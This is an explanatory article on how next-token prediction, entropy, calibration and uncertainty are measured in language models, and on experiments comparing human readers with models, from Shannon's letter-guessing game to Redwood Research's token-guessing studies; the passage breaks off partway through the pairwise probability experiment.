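# What human prediction experiments reveal about knowledge and uncertainty in pretrained language models

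## Next-word prediction, and the difference between knowing and guessing

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a text. The large models behind chat assistants all learn to predict enormous amounts of text, one small piece at a time, before anyone trains them to answer questions. People can attempt the same task. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had readers guess the next letter of a printed passage, and later researchers have run the experiment with whole words, web pages and paid participants. The later experiments show whether people or models predict better and how their errors differ. A model often spreads its probability over several continuations, sometimes because it lacks a fact and sometimes because the text could go several ways. Other researchers study the models on their own to find out whether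 anything inside the network distinguishes the two cases.

### From a context to a score

Language models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, called the context, the network computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, a program draws one token from the distribution,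 adds it to the context and runs the network again.

Pretraining is the stage at which the network learns to produce good distributions. At each position in a training text, the training program looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came next, and takes minus the logarithm of it. The average over all positions is the log loss, also called cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 q(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

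Here $q$ is the model's probability and $w_{t+1}$ the true next token. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Only the true token's probability enters the sum, so a model that put 0.44 on the true token "all" gets the same loss for that token however it divided the other 0.56.

A toy passage with two scored positions is enough to show the main measurements. The first distribution below comes from Jurafsky and Martin, and the second is invented.

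| Context | Next-token distribution | True next token | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So long and thanks for | all 0.44, the 0.33, your 0.15, that 0.08 | all | 1.18 bits | 1.75 bits |
| So long and thanks for all the | help 0.5, fish 0.25, memories 0.125, support 0.125 | fish | 2 bits | 1.75 bits |

The log loss is the average of 1.18 and 2, or 1.59 bits. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) defines perplexity as 2 raised to the power of the loss, which here gives about 3.0. Over these two positions, the model did as well as a predictor that had narrowed each choice to three equally likely tokens. Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most probable token was the right one. The model got "all" right and missed "fish", so its top-1 accuracy is one half. This measure is easy to collect from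 both people and models, but it ignores everything below the first guess. The model would have scored the same if it had given "fish" a probability of one in a million instead of 0.25.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(q) = -\sum_{w} q(w)\log_2 q(w)$$

Computing entropy doesn't require knowing the actual next token. Entropy equals what the model's average loss would be if the next token occurred with the frequencies in the predicted distribution. Both rows of the table have an entropy of 1.75 bits, but the model's loss was lower than that on the first row and higher on the second.

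Entropy also sets the floor under the loss. Write $p$ for the true frequencies with which a context continues. The expected loss is then

$$H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

where the second term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's distribution lies from the true one, and is zero only when they match. Training can shrink the second term and can do nothing about the first. Unfortunately nobody can observe $p$ for ordinary text, since most contexts occur once. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, point out the consequence: the loss shows that one model is better than another, but it is hard to tell from the loss how much either could still improve.

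### Two ways to be unsure

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in ___" has essentially one right continuation, while "Vänern is ___" has many good ones. Suppose a small model has learned only that the first blank should be a Nordic country, so it assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of "Sweden", "Norway", "Finland" and "Denmark". Suppose also that for the second prompt it assigns 0.25 to each of "a", "the", "located" and "Sweden's", and that writers do use those four equally often. Both distributions consist of the same four probabilities, so both have an entropy of 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits and a perplexity of 4.

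A better-informed model would put all its probability on "Sweden", reducing the first entropy to zero. The second would stay at 2 bits because the model already has the frequencies right. Uncertainty that more knowledge would remove is called epistemic, and uncertainty that remains because the text could continue in several ways is called aleatoric. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a fair coin as the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no extra training data would justify a better forecast than 50% heads. In the lake example, sampling a token from the second distribution always starts an acceptable sentence, while sampling from the first produces a falsehood three times in four.

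Real prompts often mix the two. Johnson and colleagues imagine a request to say something about digit 5641 of π. A model may assign a low probability to the reply "That is 7" because it does not know the digit, or because a person might equally well have replied that the digit is odd. So a low probability for one answer, like a high entropy over all of them, does not show whether the model knows the digit. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) and *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) describe the same limit for per-token entropy in general, and the latter proposes a measure based on the meanings of the candidate tokens instead.

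Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the entropy of a model's answers is not a robust sign of whether it knows the answer, especially in larger models. They drew 200 answers to each question and estimated their entropy, which should be low if a model that knows the answer keeps giving it. This held reasonably well on trivia, where entropy was lower on the questions the model got right. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, entropy became a worse signal as the models got larger, because the larger models solved harder problems and often wrote many different correct programs.

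To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, one needs something beyond a single distribution. One option is several models. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual formula, in which $\theta$ stands for the choice of model:

$$H(Y\mid X) = I(Y;\theta\mid X) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(Y\mid X,\theta)\right]$$

The term on the left is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The first term on the right measures how much the models' predictions differ and counts as epistemic uncertainty. The second is the average entropy of the individual predictions and counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If four models each put all their probability on a different country for Vänern, their average gives each country 25%. That average has an entropy of 2 bits, all of it epistemic. If each model instead gives 25% to each of "a", "the", "located" and "Sweden's",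 the average also has an entropy of 2 bits, but it is all aleatoric because the four predictions are identical.

But the labels depend on what the experimenter varies. The same paper describes a method that keeps one model and varies the reading of an ambiguous question. Disagreement then comes from the question's ambiguity, so it counts as aleatoric, and the uncertainty that remains once the reading is fixed counts as epistemic. Models can also agree because they share a limitation. Johnson and colleagues fitted a group of models to data with a feature none of them could capture, and the group converged on a confident wrong answer.

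Johnson and colleagues' own remedy is to collect two independent answers to each prompt from knowledgeable people and train a model to predict both, giving it the first answer before it predicts the second. On "Vänern is the largest lake in ___", seeing "Sweden" as the first answer should raise a well-trained model's probability for "Sweden" from 0.25 to 1, because it has learned that such questions have a single answer. On "Vänern is ___", one writer's choice of "a" doesn't show what another writer will choose, so the probability of "a" should stay at 0.25. They multiply the original probability by the increase, which gives 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 in the first case and 0 in the second. They prove that for a calibrated predictor of pairs, this product is exactly the variance of the true probability around the model's estimate. The method requires training data with two answers to every prompt,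 which ordinary text seldom provides.

### Calibration is compatible with ignorance

A predictor is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability turn out to be right. The idea comes from forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds at every other probability.

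Log loss pushes a model towards calibration. To show this, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, take all the outputs to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale all probabilities to total 1. If those outputs, as a group, occur in real text more often than the model predicts, setting $s$ slightly above 1 lowers the loss, and if they occur less often, setting it slightly below 1 does. The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is equal in size to the gap between predicted and actual frequency. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero, so the gap must be zero too. This argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, and it shows that the frequencies match only for one group of outputs at one threshold, which is much weaker than calibration at every level.

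However, a predictor can be perfectly calibrated without knowing any answers. Suppose a predictor assigns 25% to every option on 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions without reading them. It is perfectly calibrated because 1,000 of the 4,000 options, or 25%, are correct. It is guessing blindly, so its log loss is 2 bits per question. Ahdritz and colleagues use a predictor like this to separate calibration from the question of what a model knows, and Kalai and colleagues make the same point about a model that spreads its probability evenly over every possible string.

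A predictor can also be calibrated without its probabilities showing which answers it knows. Suppose two predictors have each learned the answers to 500 of the 1,000 questions and guess on the rest, so that each gets 62.5% right on average. The first puts 100% on the answers it has learned and 25% on every option elsewhere. The second makes the same picks but always puts 62.5% on its choice and 12.5% on each alternative. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first has probabilities that show which answers to trust. The first also has a lower log loss, at 1 bit per question against 1.55 for the second, so pretraining rewards a model for separating the questions it can answer from those it cannot, as well as for getting the overall rate right.

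### Looking inside, and training after pretraining

As a network turns context into a prediction, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. To test whether hidden states contain some piece of information, researchers collect them from many labeled examples and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the numbers. They usually score the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. AUROC can also score any measure of confidence. If the positive cases are correct answers, the predictor that is sure of 500 questions scores 0.9 and the one that always gives 62.5% scores 0.5, although the two are equally accurate and equally calibrated.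 As Kadavath and colleagues note, AUROC does not depend on calibration, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

A model's stage of training also matters. A base model has only been pretrained, and its distribution is an estimate of how text continues. Companies then train most models further. Jurafsky and Martin describe two later stages: instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests with good responses, and preference alignment, in which it learns to produce the kind of response that people (usually) rated higher. The distribution of the resulting post-trained model is closer to a rule for what to write than to a forecast of what someone else would have written. The argument that links log loss to calibration applies to base models, but it weakens once reinforcement learning optimises something else. Measurements so far fit this. *Trained on Tokens,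 Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found base models "remarkably calibrated" on the meaning of their answers, and calibration charts from OpenAI that Kalai and colleagues reprint show GPT-4 well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it.

### Three claims that need different evidence

In this literature, "the model knows" usually means that the model can reliably produce the right answer, with no implication of awareness. But people who say that models know what they know may mean quite different things.

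They may mean that a model is right more often when it gives its output a higher probability. Calibration charts and AUROC test this directly, but they measure only behaviour, so a model can pass without any internal signal about knowledge as such. For example, a table of how often each word followed each phrase in a corpus would give probabilities that match the frequencies in that corpus, though nobody would say the table has self-knowledge.

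A stronger claim is that the hidden states carry information about what the model knows. This is true in a trivial sense, because the network computes its output probabilities from them. The claim is more interesting if a probe can separate cases that look alike in the output, such as the two 2-bit distributions about Vänern, and Ahdritz and colleagues report probes that do something close to this. The main worry is that such a probe may have picked up a feature of the question, such as the obscurity of its topic, that applies equally to any other model. Kadavath and colleagues raise this worry about a classifier they trained to predict whether a model could answer a question, which they say might be learning "how hard is this question in general?"

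The strongest claim is that the model uses the information. A successful probe cannot establish this, because a probe can read information that plays no part in the network's later computation. To test the claim, researchers change the hidden states, for instance by adding a chosen direction to them (steering). They then check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts, and whether an arbitrary change of the same size does not have the same effect.

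Pretraining could plausibly teach a network to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty and use the distinction, though this is a conjecture. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit for next-token prediction is less clear than the benefit of telling true statements from false ones. They suggest that a network would predict better if it could tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, because each calls for a different use of the context. If the model lacks a fact that appears earlier in the text, copying it will lower the loss. But if the text could continue in many ways, an earlier continuation is a poor guide to the next one.

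### What human readers add

Experiments on people provide a standard for judging a model's predictive skill, though they cannot show what happens in its hidden states. The loss alone provides no such standard. A log loss of 3 bits per token might be close to the lowest achievable loss or far above it, depending on how predictable the text is, and that minimum is unknown. Human scores on the same text do not reveal the minimum, since people may be well above it, but they show whether a model predicts better or worse than readers who have used the language all their lives. Shlegeris and colleagues argue that next-token prediction is also the fair task for this comparison, because pretraining optimises for it and not for answering questions or writing code. A person can name the most likely next word, which gives top-1 accuracy, but cannot write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so any figure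 for human perplexity depends on an indirect method and its assumptions.

Cloze probability, the share of people who fill in a blank with a given word, also helps measure how open a context is. If nearly everyone writes the same word and the model's distribution is flat, the model is probably missing something the readers have. If the readers' answers are as spread out as the model's, the text may be open, or the readers may also lack the relevant knowledge. A hundred people who had never heard of Vänern would spread their guesses across the Nordic countries for the same reason the small model does. A wide spread of human answers is therefore good evidence of an open text only when the readers had the facts they needed.

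## Shannon's letter-guessing game and the betting version of it

In the oldest of the indirect methods, a reader guesses the next letter of a passage until the guess is right. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used such guesses to estimate the entropy of English, which is the average uncertainty about the next letter for a predictor that knows the true frequencies. The frequency tables of the time covered runs of at most three letters and gave an estimate of 3.1 bits per letter. Shannon used a human reader because a speaker of English also knows its words, idioms and grammar.

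### How the game works

Shannon reduced the text to 27 symbols, the letters A to Z and the space (which counts as a letter from here on). If all 27 were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 27 bits, or about 4.75.

In the simplest version, the reader guesses each letter once and is then told the right one. On a passage beginning "The room was not very light", a reader guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, or 69%. The misses came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text has more ways to continue. In the full version, the reader keeps guessing until they get the letter, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In a sample of 102 letters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five.

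To measure the effect of context, Shannon picked 100 passages of 15 letters at random from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject guessed each passage letter by letter, using a dictionary and tables of common letters and words. In a similar test, Shannon supplied the 100 preceding letters. The first guess was right 47 times in 100 with three letters of context and 80 times in 100 with 100 letters. Shannon calculated the results for no context and one letter of context from frequency tables rather than from guesses.

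Sources differ on who did the guessing. Shannon refers only to "the subject", and thanks his wife, Mary Shannon, and his colleague B. M. Oliver for help with the experimental work. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that his wife was the only subject, while other accounts include Oliver. Shannon's figure for 100 letters of context rests on 100 predictions by one or two people.

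### From guess counts to bounds

The sequence of guess numbers contains the same information as the text. Shannon's argument was that an identical twin of the reader, who would always guess in the same order, could rebuild the passage from the numbers alone. So the entropy of the text can be bounded using the frequencies of the numbers. Write $p_r$ for the share of letters found on guess $r$, with $p_{28}=0$, and $F$ for the entropy of the next letter given the context. Then

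$$\sum_{r=1}^{27} r\,(p_r-p_{r+1})\log_2 r \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{r=1}^{27} p_r\log_2 p_r$$

Suppose a reader guesses 75 of 100 letters correctly on the first try and the other 25 on the second.

| Guess | Share | Term in the lower bound | Term in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 × 0.50 × log₂ 1 = 0 | 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 × 0.25 × log₂ 2 = 0.50 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 |
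| Total | 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.81 bits |

Two different texts could produce these counts. In one, half the letters are certain and the other half are even choices between two candidates. The reader gets all of the certain letters and half of the others on the first guess, for a total of 75. The entropy is the average of 0 and 1, or 0.5 bits. In the other text, every letter is a choice between a 75% candidate and a 25% candidate, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. In general, the upper bound is the entropy if all positions are equally hard. The lower bound is the entropy if every position is an even choice among some number of letters, where $r(p_r-p_{r+1})$ is the share of positions with $r$ candidates.

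The upper bound holds for any reader, but the lower bound holds only for an ideal reader who always guesses letters in their true order of probability. Bad guessing spreads out the guess counts and can push the calculated lower bound above the true entropy. Shannon acknowledged this but judged from rough calculations that the formula underestimates entropy by enough to offset the error, because the possible next letters are seldom equally likely.

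After smoothing the counts, Shannon got lower and upper bounds of 3.19 and 4.03 bits with no context, and 0.6 and 1.3 bits with 100 letters of context. The bounds in between are noisy. The upper bound rises from 2.2 bits with five letters of context to 2.8 with six, although Shannon had proved that more context can never raise it for an ideal predictor. The bounds also depend on how the counts are smoothed. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney applied the same formulas to the 100-letter counts and got 0.65 and 1.24 bits from the raw counts, but 0.68 and 1.43 after his own smoothing.

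### Betting on the next letter

More data would reduce the noise but would not close the gap between the bounds. A reader who is 99% sure of a letter and one who is 40% sure both record a first guess, so the counts don't show how confident the reader was. Mahoney measured the effect by having a text-compression program play the game on Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*. The program produces probabilities, so he could calculate its loss directly, at 2.06 bits per letter. Its guess counts alone would have shown only that the loss was between 1.42 and 2.45 bits per letter.

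Thomas Cover and Roger King recovered the missing confidence in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978) by having people bet. At each letter, the player divides all of their capital among the 27 symbols. The stake on the right symbol pays back 27 times its value and the player loses the rest. If $b(x)$ is the fraction on symbol $x$, and $x$ comes up, the player's capital is multiplied by $27\,b(x)$. An even spread of 1/27 on each symbol therefore leaves it unchanged. Starting from a capital of 1, the player has after $n$ letters

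$$S_n = 27^n\prod_{t=1}^{n} b(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Because capital multiplies from one letter to the next, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the factors. If the player believes that the next symbol has probabilities $p(x)$, the expected logarithm of the next factor is

$$\sum_x p(x)\log_2\big(27\,b(x)\big) = \log_2 27 - H(p) - D(p\,\|\,b)$$

The player controls only the last term, the same divergence that appears in the expected loss of a language model. It is never negative, because the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average:

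$$-D(p\,\|\,b)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{b(x)}{p(x)}\;\le\;\log_2\sum_x b(x)=0$$

Equality requires $b = p$, so the best strategy is to bet on each letter in proportion to its probability. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, derives the same result from the general case of a horse race, where the odds may differ between horses. A player who wanted the largest expected capital after a single letter would instead bet everything on the most likely letter, and would lose it all on the first wrong guess.

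Taking logarithms of the final capital gives the estimate:

$$\log_2 27-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 b(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The right-hand side is the log loss of the bets. In the invented text where half the letters are certain, a good player multiplies their capital by 27 on the certain letters and by 13.5 on the 50–50 choices. Subtracting the average logarithm, 4.25, from 4.75 gives the correct 0.5 bits. The same calculation gives 0.81 for the text where every letter is a 75–25 choice, so betting distinguishes the two texts, which guess counts could not do.

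Twelve students and professors at Stanford bet on 75 letters in a sentence from *Jefferson the Virginian*. They could read the book up to that point, and each spent about five hours betting. According to Ren and colleagues, the individual estimates ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per letter. Averaging the players' final capital gives the 1.34 bits that Tune quotes, equivalent to turning one dollar into roughly 10⁷⁷ dollars. Combining their bets into a single set lowered the estimate to 1.25 bits. In a separate experiment, two people bet on 220 letters of a psychology book, *Contact: The First Four Minutes*, and their estimates were 1.26 and 1.30 bits.

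These estimates are much tighter than Shannon's bounds, but they depend on how well people set their stakes. Mahoney objects that people give unlikely events too much probability, which inflates the estimates. Suppose one letter has a 99% chance of coming next, and a player stakes 90% on it and 10% on the only alternative. The entropy is 0.08 bits, but the player's expected loss is 0.18 bits. An extra 0.1 bits on every easy letter would be a large error in an estimate near 1.3 bits.

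An estimate from one sentence may also not be typical. Kontoyiannis (1996), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, ran an automatic estimator based on repeated strings on five 75-letter passages of Jane Austen and got values from 1.25 to 1.84 bits. That range is about as wide as the spread among Cover and King's twelve players, and it comes entirely from the choice of passage.

### The game with 683 players

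Ren and colleagues repeated Shannon's game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people, using 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* averaging about 151 letters. First-guess accuracy rose from under 20% on the opening letter to nearly 80% at the hundredth, close to the 80% Shannon found. They also tried the betting version, but most participants gave up before finishing.

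With all the data, the upper bound reached its lowest reliable value, 1.41 bits, at the seventieth letter. The researchers then resampled their data to see what smaller experiments would have found. Samples of 100 sessions, about as many as earlier experiments had, gave estimates that averaged 1.34 bits and mostly fell between 1.12 and 1.47. With 1,000 sessions, the estimates averaged 1.41 and mostly stayed within 0.03 of that. Estimates from small samples are too low because the samples miss the rare letters that take many guesses, so Shannon's figure of 1.3 bits may underestimate his upper bound.

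Their headline figure is lower, at 1.22 bits. It comes from the 1,000 sessions that needed the fewest guesses per letter, with a fitted curve to extrapolate to unlimited context. They selected these sessions because entropy concerns the best possible prediction, so careless players should not count. But choosing sessions by their results also favours easy sentences and lucky runs, and the researchers could not stop anyone from looking up the article. Some of the drop from 1.41 to 1.22 therefore probably has nothing to do with skill. The unselected figure of 1.41 seems the safer one to draw from ordinary readers' guesses.

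### The entropy of English is not a human score

A person's log loss, like a model's, is the entropy of the text plus a penalty for wrong probabilities. All twelve of Cover and King's players bet on the same 75 letters, so the 0.61-bit gap between the best and the worst came from differences between the players. A poor or badly calibrated player has a high loss, and treating that loss as the entropy of English overstates the entropy.

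Shannon's bounds are even less suitable as human scores. The 1.3 bits is the loss of a predictor that combines a reader's ordering of the guesses with probabilities set by the experimenter, which are the same at every position (about 80% for the first guess, 7% for the second and so on). Readers who set their own probabilities could do better by varying their confidence from place to place, or worse by being confident in the wrong places. The 0.6 bits is a limit on how predictable the text might be to an ideal reader with 100 letters of context, not a loss that any predictor achieved.

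Language models now provide upper bounds on entropy by the same reasoning. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories from Reddit. At three to four characters per token, that is about 1 bit per character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) finds that four smaller models had losses within Shannon's bounds on web text at 100 characters of context. Their losses kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, so even a perfect measurement at 100 characters would not give the final value for English.

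### From letters to tokens

A token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its letters, so the letters' losses in bits add up to the token's loss. If tokens average 4.5 letters, a loss of $h$ bits per letter is $4.5h$ bits per token, which gives a perplexity of $2^{4.5h}$.

| Estimate | Bits per letter | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, lower bound | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| Shannon, upper bound | 1.3 | 58 |
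| Cover and King, twelve individuals | 1.29 to 1.90 | 56 to 375 |
| Cover and King, combined bets | 1.25 | 49 |
| Ren and colleagues, all sessions | 1.41 | 81 |
| Ren and colleagues, best 1,000 sessions | 1.22 | 45 |

Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter thus becomes a perplexity of about 7 to 60. The conversion magnifies small differences, since each extra 0.1 bits per letter raises the perplexity by 37%. Shlegeris and colleagues give perplexities of about 29, 18 and 12 for three models of increasing size on a large mixed collection of text. All three lie inside the range, so a person whose perplexity was also in the range could do better or worse than all of them. But the range bounds the entropy of the text, so a person's perplexity might not fall inside it. Shannon's readers also saw a 1948 biography without punctuation, while the models had to predict capitals, punctuation and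 numbers.

Letter-by-letter comparisons avoid the conversion, and in them the ranking of people and computers has reversed over time. In 1996 Kontoyiannis asked why people's estimates were so much lower than computers', the best of which was about 1.46 bits. In 2019 Ren and colleagues cited a neural network with a loss of 1.08 bits on Wikipedia text reduced to the same 27 symbols, lower than their own estimate of 1.22 bits for people. The network had several hundred characters of context and predicted a different text, so this comparison is suggestive at best. A fair ranking requires people and models to predict the same tokens in the same passages, as they did in a later study by Shlegeris and colleagues.

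## People against language models on web text

A figure of 12 for human perplexity has circulated since 2020, but it comes from a study in which nobody predicted any words, so it can't be compared with a language model's perplexity. Steve Omohundro set it beside a figure of 20.5 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in a 2020 presentation about the model, which implied that people predicted text much better than one of the largest language models of the day. Shlegeris and colleagues traced both figures and rejected the comparison. The figures also come from different collections of text, but this probably matters little, because GPT-2 does only slightly worse on one than on the other.

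In that study, Xiaoyu Shen and others (2017) asked people to rate sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"). The score was the number of 3s divided by the number of 0s. They fitted a cubic curve relating their language models' known perplexities to the models' scores, then extended it to the human score to estimate a perplexity for people. Their best model was a small recurrent network, so the human score lay far outside the range of the data, where a cubic curve can take almost any value. Better models would only have helped to a limited extent, because the method also assumes that whoever writes natural sentences is equally good at predicting other people's, which is doubtful.

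OpenAI gave an even lower human perplexity, about 1 to 2, for a test called LAMBADA, on which GPT-3 scored 3. OpenAI cited no source, and Shlegeris and colleagues suspect the figure was an educated guess based on how the test was built. Even if the figure were right, it would be weak evidence about human perplexity on ordinary text, because LAMBADA tests only the prediction of single words that depend on a broad context.

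The nearest precedent is a neuroscience paper, *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022), which compared people with GPT-2, a 2019 model, on the transcript of a podcast. Shlegeris and colleagues report that the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, while GPT-2 was right 36% of the time. However, one podcast is a small and unusual sample of English.

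### Guessing the next token

Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and Lawrence Chan did most of their work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They posted their results online in 2022 and, with Euan McLean, published a revised paper in 2024. Both of their experiments used OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

For the first experiment, the researchers built a website where a player enters the token that seems most likely to come next in a random passage, sees the true one, and guesses the next. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses. Some were staff or advisers of the lab, and the rest came from a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. All earned $30 an hour. Players could not enter line breaks or other invisible tokens, so the researchers dropped the 6.3% of questions that were impossible to get right.

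The players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters, was more accurate than every player. The players made enough guesses that the sampling error on their average accuracy is well under one percentage point, so chance can't explain the gap.

The original post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, gave different numbers. It put GPT-3 at 49% and used a different small model, which beat every player except one who had guessed only 70 tokens. The revised paper replaced both results.

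Seeing the test pages during training could have given a model an unfair advantage. GPT-Neo was trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection that may include some of OpenWebText. So the researchers compared its accuracy on Pile passages it had trained on with its accuracy on Pile passages held out of training. GPT-Neo-125M got 48.1% on the training passages and 48.3% on the held-out ones, and two larger models showed equally small differences. Memorised pages therefore explain very little of the lead.

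Practice didn't seem to help much either. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took roughly five hours, and their accuracies ranged from 26% to 32%, around the average for all players. But this only shows that the most persistent players did no better overall than the others. Measuring whether players improved would require comparing each player's early guesses with their later ones.

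A stronger argument for the players is that they had to guess in GPT-2's tokens, which they had not studied. These include leading spaces, punctuation marks and fragments of words. The website blocked strings that were not tokens, but a player who had the right word in mind could still enter the wrong piece of it. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, which made up 62% of the text, the gap between people and models shrank considerably.

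The filter removes the tokenisation problem, but it also removes many rare proper names. Tokenisers tend to split these names, and models may really know them better than people do. The full set of tokens probably overstates the models' advantage in predicting language, and the filtered set may understate it.

Top-1 accuracy also gives no credit for near misses. One reader who tried the game described guessing "deserved" where the text had "earned", and "drive" where it had "dedication". Both guesses score zero, though they show a good grasp of the passage. Models are scored the same way, but they have been trained on enough text to learn which of two near-synonyms writers prefer in a given phrase.

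### Working out a probability from pairs

Perplexity would give some credit for such near misses, but asking a player "how likely is *earned* here?" reveals the answer. In the second experiment, each player instead saw a prompt of at most 120 tokens and two candidates for the next token, the true one and one from a language model. The player estimated the probability that a given candidate was the true one, choosing from 1%, 99% and the multiples of 10% in between.

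Write $h(x)$ for the probability that a reader gives to token $x$ after some prompt, and $y$ for the true token. An answer of 80% for $y$ against $x$ means that the reader finds $x$ a quarter as likely as $y$, since 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Call this ratio

$$r(x,y)=\frac{h(x)}{h(y)}$$

The reader's probabilities must add up to 1 over the whole vocabulary. Adding up the ratios therefore gives $1/h(y)$, and so

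$$h(y)=\frac{1}{\sum_x r(x,y)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the reader judges the two wrong ones to be half and a quarter as likely as the true one. The ratios to the true token are then 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75. We can therefore calculate the reader's probability for the true token as 1/1.75, or about 0.57, without asking the reader to state it.

With the real vocabulary this would take about 50,000 questions for every position in the text. But most of the sum comes from a few likely tokens, so the researchers used importance sampling, a standard way to estimate a long sum from a few of its terms. They let GPT-2-small, the smallest GPT-2 model, draw the rival tokens. If it gives token $x$ a probability of $g(x)$, then $x$ comes up in a share $g(x)$ of the draws, and dividing its ratio by $g(x)$ compensates for that:

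$$\sum_x r(x,y)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r(x_i,y)}{g(x_i)}$$

In the three-token example, if GPT-2-small gives the true token a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, the corrected ratios are 1/0.5 = 2, 0.5/0.25 = 2 and 0.25/0.25 = 1. These occur 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, so their long-run average is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, the correct value. If GPT-2-small's probabilities had matched the reader's exactly, every corrected ratio would have been 1.75 and a single draw would have been enough. The method needs fewer questions when the reference model's probabilities are closer to the reader's.

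In practice the researchers multiplied each term by $g(y)$, which makes the average an estimate of $g(y)/h(y)$. The logarithm of this ratio is the reader's extra loss on that token compared with GPT-2-small. In the example the average is 0.875, and log₂ 0.875 is −0.19, so the reader's loss is 0.19 bits lower than the model's. Averaging over many tokens and adding GPT-2-small's known loss gives the human log loss, which converts to perplexity.

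Fifty-four people took part, again lab staff and members of the Facebook group. Nineteen of them answered a set of 40 questions and eleven answered a set of 80, for a total of 1,640 comparisons. That is only about a dozen answers for each true token, so the researchers had to pool the players' responses. They did this by assuming that everyone has the same next-token distribution for a given prompt, an assumption they called "dubious" in the 2022 post.

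The assumption also biases the result against people. Suppose one reader gives the true token a probability of 50% and another gives it 5%. Their losses are 1 bit and 4.3 bits, which average 2.7 bits. The pooled estimate instead averages their sums of ratios, 2 and 20, to get 11, which corresponds to a loss of 3.5 bits. Whenever readers disagree, pooling this way gives a higher loss than the average of their individual losses.

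### A score that rewards the right answer to the wrong question

Because GPT-2-small draws the rival tokens, a player who considers how the rival was chosen may not give the answer the researchers want. Suppose a player thinks token A has a 40% chance of coming next and token B a 10% chance. The researchers want an answer that reflects this 4 to 1 ratio, which is 80% for A. But suppose GPT-2-small also gives A 40% and B 10%. Then the probability that A is real and B is the rival is proportional to 0.4 × 0.1, and the probability that B is real and A is the rival is proportional to 0.1 × 0.4. These are equal, so the player's best answer is 50%. A player who thought GPT-2-small's choices were indistinguishable from real text would answer 50% every time, and the answers would contain no information about $h$.

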